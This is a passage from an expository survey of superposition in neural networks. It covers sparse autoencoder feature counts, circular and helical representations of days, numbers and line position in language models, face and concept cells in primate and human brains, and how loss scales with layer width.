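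A feature's effects on the model's output are better evidence for its interpretation, because the autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on what the network does with them. If a direction responds to Arabic text and also makes Arabic characters more likely, the effect on output is independent evidence that it represents Arabic. There is no reason to expect a random direction to favour Arabic characters. But each feature has to be tested separately, and the most detailed tests covered features that the researchers had selected. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they lack rigorous methods for checking whether features faithfully capture a model's computations.

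The part of the activations that the dictionary doesn't explain, which researchers call dark matter, was up to 35 per cent of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet. It could consist of many rare features, errors made by the encoder, or features that can't be represented by a single direction, such as the circle formed by the days of the week. The dictionary can still contain many genuine features, but we can't use it to count all the model's features.

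### Estimating how many features are stored and active

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to reduce the dependence on dictionary size by giving less weight to features that are rarely or weakly active. They calculate each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation strength in a large sample and define the effective number of features as

F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

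Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one feature has 70 per cent of the total and the others have 10 per cent each, F is about 2.6. The researchers interpret F as the number of neurons needed to represent the features without interference, and F/n as a measure of superposition.

In toy models with 20 features and 5 neurons, this measure correlated at 0.94 with values calculated directly from the weights. On a small task with a limited number of meaningful features, F levelled off as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty it kept rising, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to splitting. They therefore trust comparisons made with the same settings more than absolute numbers.

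For one early layer of the smallest Pythia model, they found 21,000 active features and an effective number of 5,600. Elsewhere they give a peak of 10,000 for this layer, or 20 times its number of neurons. That ratio implies about 500 neurons, which is the width of the layer's output. The layer has about 2,000 neurons internally, and counting those instead would give a ratio of about 5. Both ratios are above 1, as superposition predicts, but as with the coloured shapes, a dictionary that lists combinations as separate features raises F even if the network has no superposition.

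F also differs from the number M in the theory. In the example with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent, F is 2.6, but a linear readout still needs four dimensions to recover exactly four features that can vary independently. Rare features add little to F, even though superposition is mainly an explanation of how a layer can store many of them.

An error in M changes the estimated number of neurons required less than an error in k does. If the figures for Claude 3 Sonnet are right, with k = 300 and M = 12 million, the formula for sparse optimisation, k × log(M/k), gives about 3,200 neurons, times an unknown constant. Raising M to a billion increases this only to 4,500, while doubling k nearly doubles it. Applying a simple threshold to each reading requires more neurons. For equally strong features and 0.04 false alarms per input, the earlier rule n = 8k × ln(M/P) gives about 47,000. Anthropic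 has not published the width of Claude 3 Sonnet, so outsiders cannot compare these figures with the layer's actual width.

The figure of 300 is uncertain because it depends partly on the penalty λ, and a weaker penalty would have allowed more directions to be active at once. Templeton and colleagues used the same penalty for all three dictionaries, and the average number active at once stayed below 300 while the number of active directions in the dictionary as a whole grew elevenfold. Some of the 300 may be fragments of one split feature, while a single direction may represent a combination of several features. The count k also includes many directions that track details such as the syntax of code or a position in a list, rather than ideas a person would recognise.

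## Concepts that occupy more than one direction

The counts so far assume that each feature has one direction and varies only in strength. That works for "is in French", but a day of the week is a position in a cycle. Suppose a layer places the days on a circle in a plane, with Monday at (1, 0) and each later day 51.4 degrees further round. The first coordinate is then 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. Reading along a tilted direction can give all seven days different values, but not in weekday order. Almost every value would still match two points on the circle, so finding the position requires both coordinates.

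The circle makes some calculations simple. Moving two days ahead is a turn of 102.9 degrees from any starting day, and each new coordinate is a fixed weighted sum of the two old coordinates. The circle also fits seven days into two dimensions, which works because only one day is active at a time. If Monday and Thursday were both active at full strength, their sum would point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday.

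*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) describes such a concept as a space of possible values, such as a line for time or a sphere for places on Earth. A network represents the concept with a manifold, which is a continuous copy of that space among the network's activation vectors. The copy can bend, so it may span more dimensions than the concept has. For example, one number is enough to give a position on a circle, but the circle itself spans two dimensions.

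### Days and months

A group of directions that looks like one feature may be several. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) proposed that a feature can be split if some rotation and shift divides its coordinates into two groups that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, while dog breeds, each with its own direction, might never be active together. A unit circle can't be split in either way. If its first coordinate is 1, the second must be 0, and rotating the circle doesn't remove this dependence.

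They looked for such features in two open language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, starting from the directions that sparse autoencoders had found:

1. Group directions that have a high cosine with one another.
2. Rebuild the activation vectors from the directions in one group only.
3. Plot the results, and measure how dependent the coordinates remain under every rotation and how many points fit in one narrow band.

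In GPT-2, Engels and colleagues found circles this way for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively out of 1,000 on the combined measures. In Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 groups and found the days and months again, but nothing else that was clearly of this kind.

Researchers tested whether models use the circles of days and months by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 and 10, although it has the circles too. The researchers then changed the day or month inside Mistral 7B and a third model, Llama 3 8B. They fitted a plane in which each day had a place on a circle, moved the activation vector to another day's place, and set the vector's components outside the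 plane to their average values. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about the other day.

The intervention also moved the vector to points that no real day occupies, at 100 angles and at distances from zero to twice the radius of the circle. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day. Intermediate times fell at intermediate points on the circle, with "very early on Monday" closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" was. Because the intervention averaged out the rest of the vector, it shows that the circle is enough to determine the answer, but the model may also represent the day elsewhere.

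The circles probably come from regularities in text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them. They proved that this symmetry produces circles in word vectors, similar to the circle of months that correlated features formed in toy models. The circle persisted in vectors of moderate dimension even after they removed every sentence containing two months. They attribute this to a hidden variable, such as the time of year, that also affects how often each month appears with other words.

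### Numbers on a helix

A number has a size as well as repeating properties, such as its last digit and whether it is even. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three language models represent the numbers from 0 to 99 with a line for size and four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, and they call the whole shape a generalized helix. It has nine coordinates, one for the line and two for each circle.

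Adding two numbers adds their angles. On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. Their sum is 432 degrees, or one full turn plus 72 degrees. The number at 72 degrees is 2, the last digit of 12. A weighted sum of the old coordinates can't give the new ones, because the formula multiplies them: cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. In the model GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark traced this step mainly to layers of neurons in the middle of the network.

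"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested the helix by running GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing that number's activation vector with the helix's approximation of the vector for the right number. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the complete correct vector. An approximation using only the nine directions along which the vectors varied most raised it by 6.13, and one using a polynomial in the number raised it by 3.09. But the helix did worse than those nine directions on whole-number division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. It therefore captures most of what GPT-J uses for addition, but not everything the model represents about numbers.

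### Position in a line of text

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, with no information about page layout, so it has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the line width and check whether the next word fits.

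Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions contained 95 per cent of their variation. A linear readout still explained 98.5 per cent of the variance in the character count. A linear readout can succeed on a curve that advances steadily along one direction while bending in others.

Two tests support the claim that the model uses this curve. In the first, removing the six dimensions in an early layer harmed predictions of line breaks much more than predictions of other tokens. In the second, a line had reached 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. Replacing only the six-dimensional part of the activation vectors with the average for a different character count changed whether the model broke the line.

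*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tested a simpler curve, an idealized helix in three dimensions, which explained only 18 per cent of the variance for counts from 20 to 300. Removing those three dimensions had little effect at first but increased the error as lines got wider. Evidence that a model uses a curve therefore does not establish the curve's exact shape or range.

The extra dimensions also help the model compare two counts. Its attention heads, which move information between tokens, can rotate one curve to line it up with another. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that align each character count with a slightly larger line width, so the heads respond when the end of the line is near. The rotation raised the cosine between the vectors for counts and widths from at most about 0.25 to nearly 1. If each quantity had only one dimension, the comparison would multiply the two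 numbers, and the product would keep growing instead of peaking where they match.

### The cost of storing 100 positions

An example with 100 positions shows the trade-off between a line, a curve and separate directions. Suppose no vector may be longer than 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 affects every dimension. The readout picks the position whose vector is nearest. The three codes are:

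- **A line.** The positions are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, so neighbours are 2/99 = 0.02 apart.
- **A curve in six dimensions.** The vector consists of three circles of equal size. As the position runs from 1 to 100, the vector goes round the first circle once, the second twice and the third three times. For simplicity, position 100 is next to position 1.
- **Perpendicular directions.** Each position has its own dimension, so any two are √2 = 1.41 apart.

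For the curve, the squared distance between positions d steps apart is (4/3) × [sin²(πd/100) + sin²(2πd/100) + sin²(3πd/100)], so neighbouring positions are 0.14 apart.

| Code | Dimensions | Distance between neighbours | Wrong readings | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 0.02 | 84% | about 2 positions |
| Curve | 6 | 0.14 | 18% | 1 position |
| Perpendicular | 100 | 1.41 | almost none | any position |

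The curve uses six times as many dimensions as the line and places neighbours almost seven times as far apart. To match this spacing, the line would have to run from −6.7 to 6.7. Networks often rescale activation vectors to a common length, which would undo much of the gain from lengthening the line. The perpendicular code is the most accurate but uses nearly 17 times as many dimensions as the curve.

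Its mistakes can also be much larger. If the noise rises to 0.3, it misreads the position about 22 per cent of the time, and each wrong position is equally likely, so it confuses position 50 with 90 as often as with 51. The curve is wrong more often at this noise level, but usually by only a few positions. This is a sensible trade-off for line breaking, because neighbouring counts usually require the same decision.

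The overlap between neighbours is useful, as in coarse coding. Positions five apart on the curve overlap by 0.78, so a later neuron that responds to one also responds to the other. A more tightly wound curve reduces this overlap. If the curve goes round its three circles once, three times and nine times, neighbours are 0.34 apart and fewer than one reading in 1,000 is wrong, but the overlap between positions five apart falls to 0.20. The best curve depends on how much precision the task needs and how widely one position's effects should extend to its neighbours.

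Fitting a long curve into few dimensions also makes distant positions overlap. In the first curve, the overlap falls to −0.44 for positions 21 apart, returns to about zero at 35 and is −0.33 at 50. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar rise and fall, which they call ringing, in the model's vectors. They reproduced it by simulating 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. Ringing is the same kind of interference that arises between separate features in superposition.

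### How curved features change the count

The character count is one concept with 150 values, which lie on a curve in six dimensions. The dictionary that Gurnee and colleagues used describes it with ten directions. Each direction responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and usually two are active at once. Counting directions would therefore give ten features for what is arguably one. Counting dimensions can instead give too few, since the seven days of the week, which people name as separate concepts, occupy only two.

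Representing a curve with many directions differs from ordinary feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary finds more specific versions of a direction. Even a perfect dictionary may need many directions for a curve, because a few straight directions only approximate it piece by piece. Engels and colleagues trained autoencoders on an artificial circle. When ten directions were available, they spread out around the circle, and no arrangement was more natural than another. On the character-count curve, dictionaries of different sizes settled on similar ranges, although some also split a range according to line width. A larger dictionary therefore does not always cut a curve into smaller pieces.

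*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined how sparse autoencoders represent concepts that form curves in the model Llama 3.1 8B, such as colours, temperatures and years. Ideally, an autoencoder would use a small fixed group of directions for each curve, about one for each dimension the curve occupies. The five types of autoencoder trained for the study instead spread each curve over a larger, partly redundant set. Among the directions for years, many responded to the last digit and others to the decade. In artificial data with known shapes, a compact group appeared only when the number of active directions was in a narrow range, so the number of directions used for a concept also depends on the autoencoder's settings.

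Counting concepts instead of directions would lower the estimates for large models but would not by itself remove superposition. If every concept accounted for ten directions, a dictionary with 12 million active directions would describe 1.2 million concepts, still far more than the thousands of neurons in a typical layer. Bhalla and colleagues define superposition for curved features by adding up the dimensions each feature occupies. If the total exceeds n, the features must share dimensions.

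Whole planes can be nearly perpendicular, just as directions can. Two planes overlap by at most ε if no direction of length 1 in one overlaps any in the other by more than ε. Engels and colleagues proved that the number of q-dimensional features can still grow exponentially with n. Their guarantee has q² in the denominator of the exponent because they built each feature's space from q nearly perpendicular directions, whose small overlaps can add up. With 4,000 neurons and a tolerance of 0.2, this method guarantees only about 1,900 planes, compared with 2.4 × 10¹⁷ single directions. This bound is loose, since choosing whole planes at random and applying the earlier probability bound to a grid of directions within them guarantees more than a trillion planes.

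How often a feature is active therefore matters more than the difficulty of packing planes. Features can share dimensions only if few of them are active at once. Rare concepts meet this condition, but a character count is present in almost every line of text. Gurnee and colleagues note that such a dense feature is less suited to superposition. Its six dimensions may be largely unavailable to other concepts.

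### Exceptions or the normal case

The examples above can be read as exceptions to a mostly linear picture. Nearly all of them are ordered quantities, and Engels and colleagues found only a handful among thousands of groups. The curves also lie in small subspaces and add to other features in the usual way, so Engels and colleagues still call them linear and reject only the claim that every feature has one dimension. Even Gurnee and colleagues relied on ordinary directions to find the character-count curve and to describe how the model chooses the next word.

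Bhalla and colleagues argue that the basic units of analysis should be geometric objects rather than single directions. This would explain why autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different directions, since many sets of directions can cover the same curve. It would also explain why adding a single direction can be an unreliable way to change a model's behaviour, because this can push the activation vector off the curve. When the researchers moved the vector from one concept value towards the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the output probabilities changed smoothly.

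Researchers have also found more complex shapes. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, recovered the positions of objects in the night sky, as points on a sphere, from models with around 100 billion parameters. In all but one model, the median error was as low as 12 to 21 degrees. Recovering a sphere from a model does not show that the model uses it. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found curved surfaces that encode a model's estimates of probability distributions, but left open how to extend the method to ordinary language, where continuous variables are harder to identify.

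The small number of known cases is weak evidence that curves are rare. Engels and colleagues grouped directions by cosine similarity, which can miss a curve because directions that cover different parts of it can be nearly perpendicular. When Bhalla and colleagues compared ways of grouping directions for colours, days and temperatures, cosine similarity failed to recover the three concepts, while measures based on which directions are active together separated them clearly. One of those measures also revealed a curve that nobody had specified in advance, which represents the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. But the comparison used only three directions for each of three known concepts, and Bhalla and colleagues consider the method unreliable when a direction responds to several concepts. Most features in language models could still be single directions, and no existing search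 is thorough enough to measure what proportion are.

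## Recordings from animal and human brains

Researchers can read every neuron in a language model, but they have to guess what its features are. Although electrodes in a brain record only a few dozen nerve cells out of many millions, researchers choose which pictures to show the subject, so they know what changed from one to the next. Brain recordings therefore provide a separate test of how few cells can represent a rich concept.

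### Faces from about 200 cells

Macaques have patches of cortex whose cells respond mainly to faces. To find out what these cells encode, Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The code for facial identity in the primate brain*, first turned faces into numbers. They marked 58 landmarks on each of 200 photographs to record the shape of each face. They then warped every photograph to the average shape, which left only differences in appearance, such as hair colour. They kept the 25 main ways the shapes varied and the 25 main ways the appearances varied. Together these formed a 50-dimensional face space in which every point is a realistic face.

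They drew 2,000 faces at random from this space and showed them to two monkeys while recording a total of 205 cells. A cell's response was roughly

r = c₀ + c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₅₀f₅₀,

where f₁ to f₅₀ are the coordinates of the face and the other numbers are fixed for each cell. The weights c₁ to c₅₀ define one direction in face space, the cell's axis, and the response depends only on how far a face lies along it. Suppose a cell has a baseline of 10 spikes per second and only two non-zero weights, 2 and −1. Faces with the coordinates (1, 0), (2, 2) and (0, −2) then all produce 12 spikes per second, however different they look.

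Chang and Tsao tested this prediction in 22 cells. For each cell, they worked out the axis during the recording, generated 144 faces to suit that cell, and showed them to the monkey. The responses varied only 8.5 per cent as much at right angles to the axis as along it. The axis model explained 57 per cent of the variance in the responses, and noise in the cells limited any model to about 72 per cent. A rival model, in which each cell has one preferred face and responds less to faces further from it, explained 42 per cent.

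Decoding reverses the equation, using a linear readout of the 205 responses to estimate each of the 50 coordinates. Chang and Tsao fitted these readouts on 1,999 faces and used them to estimate the coordinates of the remaining face. When they compared such estimates with 40 faces, the closest face was the correct one about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent by chance.

The decoder can handle a face outside its training set because it stores the relation between responses and coordinates, not the faces themselves, and a new face is a new combination of coordinates. A decoder that looked up the most similar set of responses among the other faces did much worse. The test was limited, though, because the left-out face came from the same 50-dimensional space as the rest. Chang and Tsao expect that monkey faces or facial expressions would add more axes.

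This is composition rather than superposition, because 205 cells are enough to represent 50 features without any overlap. The cells do mix the features, though. The average cell responded to about six, so each feature affected about 25 cells on average. Even if each feature had only two distinguishable values, 50 features could describe about 10¹⁵ faces. The cells can therefore represent far more faces than there are cells, but this isn't evidence that a brain region holds more features than it has cells.

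Some researchers think the paper claimed too much. In a commentary on it, Rossion and Taubert (2017) point out that others had long proposed a population code for faces, and call the alternative of one cell per face a straw man. The axes may also be simpler than they look. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* swapped eyes, mouths and heads between photographs of macaques and found that cells were tuned mostly to single parts, with little selectivity for combinations. According to *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, face cells start with the axis they use for objects in general, then switch to a different one about 100 milliseconds after a face appears. The same cells can therefore carry different features at different moments, and a single activation vector would not reveal this sharing.

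### Cells that respond to one person

Cells behave very differently in the human medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. In a later session, the researchers showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had triggered a response.

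One cell responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and to none of the other 80 pictures, including those of her with Brad Pitt. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, photographs of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name. A third site responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient thought both buildings were the Opera House, so the response depended on what the patient thought the picture showed rather than on how it looked.

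Of 993 recorded units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and only 51 of these responded consistently to different pictures of the same person or thing. Eight of the 132 also responded to the written name of what was pictured and to no other name. *An extension of the localist representation theory* cites a later recording of a cell that responded to pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and more weakly to Whoopi Goldberg.

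The axis code from the macaque face patches doesn't seem to extend to the human medial temporal lobe. *Task Modulation of Single-Neuron Activity in the Human Amygdala and Hippocampus* looked for cells that respond to a weighted sum of facial features. In one test, 6.2 per cent of cells did so, when chance alone would give 5 per cent. Rey, Gori and colleagues, in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, argue that cells in the medial temporal lobe mostly leave out sensory detail, and that a full memory combines these cells with others elsewhere in the cortex that supply the detail.

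### How many cells respond to one item

If the brain had only one Jennifer Aniston cell, finding it among a few dozen recorded cells would be extremely unlikely. In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) used this reasoning to estimate sparseness, *a*, which they define as the fraction of all items to which a cell responds. A cell that responds to only one of *U* items has *a* = 1/*U*, and in a fully distributed code *a* is 1/2.

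A single cell says little about a. If we start with every value equally likely and a cell responds to none of 88 pictures, the average estimate is still 1/90, or 1.1 per cent. Waydo and colleagues therefore pooled the cells recorded together in each session, using 1,425 units from 34 sessions, and arrived at 0.54 per cent. The rest is multiplication:

1. The medial temporal lobes contain about a billion cells. If 0.54 per cent respond to a typical item, that is about 5 million cells.
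2. An adult recognises perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 different objects. If a cell responds to 0.54 per cent of them, it serves about 50 to 150.

The estimate depends on what counts as a response. Waydo and colleagues required activity five standard deviations above the baseline, and lowering the threshold to three raises the estimate to 1.2 per cent. The estimate may also be too high because most cells near an electrode stay silent and are not counted, and because the patients saw pictures of things they knew well, which may activate more cells than average. Waydo and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound.

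Waydo and colleagues also checked their sparseness estimate against the number of cells that responded in each session. A cell with a sparseness of 0.54 per cent responds to at least one of 88 pictures with probability 1 − 0.9946⁸⁸, or 38 per cent, so about 16 of the 42 units in a typical session should respond. On average only 8 did. The number of pictures that produced a response was 16.4, much closer to the predicted 17.9. The researchers consider the agreement very good, but half the expected number of units responded to nearly the expected number of pictures, which suggests that cells differ greatly in how many pictures they respond to. If a quarter of the cells produced all the responses, the prediction would fall to about 9 units, and each of those cells would respond to roughly 200 to 650 items. Showing several pictures of the same person in a session would also reduce the number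 of units expected to respond.

### Whether a cell has only one meaning

Localists hold that a highly selective cell codes for one familiar thing, as it appears to. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers is their best-known advocate. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he stresses that the theory has always been about familiar items only, since nobody supposes that the brain has a cell reserved for a face it has never seen. In *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, Bowers, Martin and Gale criticize the evidence against the theory on the same grounds.

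A fair objection to the face-patch results is that Chang and Tsao's monkeys saw computer-generated faces of strangers. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* notes that earlier work had examined the axis code only for unfamiliar faces, and it tested familiar ones too. In the later phase of the response, cells responded more weakly on average to familiar faces, but their responses still differed widely from one familiar face to another, so the cells carried information about both familiarity and identity.

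Quian Quiroga and colleagues reject the idea that each cell they recorded represents only one concept, because some units responded to more than one person and half an hour of recording covers only a tiny part of what a patient knows. At the estimated sparseness of 0.54 per cent, a cell would respond to 108 of 20,000 items. If one of the 88 pictures sets off such a cell, the chance that none of the other 87 does is 0.9946⁸⁷, or 62 per cent. Most of these cells would therefore appear to respond to only one item, and a 95 per cent chance of finding a second would require about 550 more pictures.

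Waydo and colleagues also argue that responses were too frequent for each cell to represent only one item. If each cell responded to exactly one of 20,000 items, a session with 42 units and 88 pictures would produce 42 × 88/20,000 = 0.18 responses on average, or about one every five sessions. The actual sessions had about 8 responsive units each. But a localist can question the figure of 20,000. A cell that responded to only one item would also have a sparseness of 0.54 per cent if there were only 185 items, and Waydo and colleagues themselves suggest that these cells might track a few hundred recently seen or familiar items instead of everything the patient knows.

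The few units that responded to two items are harder for a localist to explain. Eight of the 51 consistent units responded to two individuals or to an individual and an object. Six of those eight were multi-units, which combine signals from several cells that could not be separated, so two neighboring cells that each responded to one item would produce the same recording. The other two were among the 30 well-isolated cells.

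Later recordings give better evidence that concepts share neurons. *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* (Reber, Bausch and colleagues, 2019) reports recordings of 4,917 units in 25 patients who looked at 100 pictures, ten from each of ten categories. A classifier trained on some members of a category could also categorize members it had not been trained on. This would be impossible if every cell responded to only one item. A localist could still argue that the weak responses to related items are a by-product and play no part in identifying them, and decoding alone can't refute that. *Locating object knowledge in the brain* argues in reply to Bowers that his view of distributed codes is too narrow, which makes selective cells seem like evidence against all such codes.

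### Holding several items at once

Bowers and his colleagues also have an argument for selective cells that doesn't depend on the recordings. When several items are active together in a code without selective cells, their patterns often blend into one that could also stand for other items, a problem related to the binding problem. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe* (2014), they trained a network to hold several words at the same time and found that it developed highly selective units. The cortex also has to hold several items at once in short-term memory, which would explain why it has selective cells.

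The argument explains selectivity well, but it doesn't get as far as one meaning per cell. Rosenfeld and Touretzky's formula for symbol memories gives the number of cells needed to hold several items out of 20,000, with a 1 per cent risk that some absent item appears to be present:

| Items held at once | Cells needed if each item uses half of them | Cells needed if each item uses 0.54% of them |
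|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2,700 |
| 5 | 920 | 2,750 |
| 10 | 30,000 | 2,830 |
| 20 | 30 million | 2,990 |

The dense code is far more efficient for one item but unworkable for twenty at once, as Bowers would predict. The sparse code is almost as efficient for twenty as for one, even though each of its cells takes part in the patterns of about 108 items. Sparse patterns are therefore enough to prevent blending. The formula assumes that patterns are unrelated and cells never misfire. Real cells would need considerable redundancy, but 5 million cells per item leaves ample room for that.

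Selective cells can also draw on inputs that are not selective. Chang and Tsao call it trivial to build cells for individual faces from axis cells by adding one nonlinear step, and were surprised to find no such cells in the face patches. Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin argue more generally that small groups of cells can be enough for such tasks because unrelated patterns are nearly perpendicular in high-dimensional spaces.

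Suppose a cell has 100 inputs, each of which is +1 or −1 at random for every item, and its weights match the pattern of one item. An item's score is the weighted sum of the inputs, scaled so that the matching item scores 1. The other items score close to 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the cell responds to scores above 0.5, the chance that any of 20,000 other items activates it is less than 1 in 500. With only 30 inputs, about 50 of the 20,000 would activate it. A cell can therefore be almost perfectly selective even though all of its inputs help represent every item. The weakness of this argument is that it assumes the patterns are unrelated. Two actresses from the same television series probably have similar patterns, so the cell would be much more likely to respond to both.

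### Mixed selectivity

Many cells elsewhere in the brain respond to combinations of unrelated things, such as which picture an animal saw and which task it is doing. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. Rigotti and colleagues (2013) argued that nonlinear mixing is useful because it gives the population's activity more dimensions, which lets later cells read out more functions with a weighted sum.

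Four on/off properties give 16 possible situations, and there are 65,536 ways to divide those situations into "respond" and "don't respond". If each cell responds to one property or to a weighted sum of several, a later cell that applies a threshold to a weighted sum of their outputs can learn only 1,882 of these divisions. It can learn all 65,536 if the cells respond to particular combinations of properties. The drawback, as with all conjunctive coding, is that the number of combinations doubles with each added property.

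Representing faces may not require nonlinear mixing. Chang and Tsao trained a simple network to identify one of 200 faces using either axis cells, which mix facial features linearly, or cells that each respond to the distance from one example face, which is a nonlinear mixture. The nonlinear cells did better when the faces varied in only a few dimensions, but above six dimensions the two kinds did about equally well. With only ten input cells, axis cells did better from four dimensions upwards. When the items already vary in many independent ways, linear mixing leaves enough dimensions for a readout to tell them apart.

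Mixing can also make the parts harder to recover, as Orhan and Ma (2015) found for stimuli that appear together. In the face code, for example, two faces might appear side by side, with every cell responding with the average of its responses to each. Because the responses are linear, the cells would respond exactly as they would to a single face halfway between the two. All pairs with the same midpoint would produce the same responses, so no readout could tell them apart, even though there are four times as many cells as dimensions. If some cells gave more weight to the left face and others to the right, a linear readout could in principle recover all 100 coordinates of the two faces from 205 different sums.

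Mixed cells are weak evidence for superposition, as polysemantic neurons are in artificial networks. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that some cells in a code that uses superposition may still respond to a single feature, so selective cells are not strong evidence against it either. Researchers would have to compare the number of features with the number of cells in a region to settle the question, but they can record only a small sample of the cells.

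Differences in how features are arranged across neurons can also make it hard to compare one brain with another, or with an artificial network. Liu and colleagues calculated how similar two systems appear on standard measures when each stores the same M features along unrelated random directions in n neurons. The similarity is only about n/(n + M), so with 1,000 neurons and 10,000 features it is 9 per cent, even though the two systems represent exactly the same things. In pretrained vision and language models, they found higher similarity when they compared features recovered by sparse autoencoders instead of raw activations. They did not test brain recordings, where a low similarity could also reflect a different arrangement of the same features.

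## Measured costs and limits of shared codes

Researchers can measure some effects of sharing neurons without counting features. One is how quickly a model's errors fall as its layers get wider.

### Loss against width

As language models grow, their loss in predicting text falls along a smooth curve. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose that overlap between directions explains part of this curve. They trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues with M = 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 neurons. On average one feature was active at a time, and some features were much more frequent than others, as some words are in real text.

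In one experiment, weight decay controlled how much the network shared its neurons. Positive weight decay shrinks the vectors that represent features, so the network keeps few features beyond the n most frequent. Negative weight decay pushes every vector towards length 1, so the network keeps all the features. The loss has a different cause in each case.

If the network keeps exactly n features at right angles, all its loss comes from the features it drops. An active feature takes a value between 0 and 2, whose average square is 4/3, so dropping a feature with frequency p adds 4p/3 to the loss. If the i-th most frequent feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^1.2, the loss is 0.18 with 512 neurons and 0.13 with 1,024. Doubling the number of neurons removes only 29 per cent of the loss because the 512 extra features the network can then keep are rare.

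If the network keeps every feature, the loss comes mainly from interference:

1. Suppose only feature j is active, with strength x. The readout of another feature i picks up x(dᵢ · dⱼ), which adds x²(dᵢ · dⱼ)² to the squared error.
2. When M is much larger than n, the average squared overlap is about 1/n. This holds for random directions and, by the Welch bound, for the best possible arrangement too.
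3. The errors on all the other features therefore add up to about x² × M/n, and doubling the width halves them.

A typical overlap shrinks as 1/√n, and the loss depends on its square, so the loss shrinks as 1/n. ReLU and the biases remove part of the error, but Liu and colleagues argue that they don't change how the error depends on n.

The loss of the trained networks matched this prediction. It was proportional to 1/nᵃ, with fitted exponents a of 1.01 ± 0.05, 1.0 ± 0.1 and 0.89 ± 0.05 for three very different distributions of feature frequency. The rule has limits even in toy models. Guo and colleagues found it only once the layer was wide enough to keep every feature. If frequencies fall off very steeply, the loss falls faster than 1/n. This is because only about n²/2 directions can keep their overlaps near the minimum, so the rarest features crowd together and cause most of the loss.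 Widening the layer quickly reduces the number of these crowded features.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on language models by treating each token as a feature. A language model's output layer has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the dot product of its direction with the final activation vector. The directions must overlap because more than 50,000 of them have to fit into a few thousand dimensions at most. Across four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/n.

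Language models don't train on squared error, so the derivation needs another step. Liu and colleagues expanded the models' actual loss in powers of the overlaps. The first-order term reflects which tokens can follow the same text, such as "cats" and "dogs" after "I like", and doesn't depend on width. The squared overlaps are the first term that does. The researchers then measured the loss on four collections of text and fitted

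loss = C/nᵃ + L₀,

where L₀ covers whatever doesn't depend on width, such as the unpredictability of the text itself. The fit gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for another family of models, Chinchilla, imply 0.88 ± 0.06.

Both exponents are close to the predicted value of 1, but they are weak evidence that overlap is the cause. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/n, so an untrained output layer would pass the same overlap test. The overlap measurements also cover only the output layer and use tokens, which are a poor substitute for the millions of features that sparse autoencoders find inside a model. Wider models are usually deeper too, so a fit to width alone can't separate the effects of width and depth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the other layers add their own loss, and suggest that it falls at a similar rate. They also cite an earlier theory that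 predicts a loss proportional to 1/n because many parts of the network do the same task and their noise averages out. Changing the overlap in a language model while keeping its width fixed would be a more direct test.

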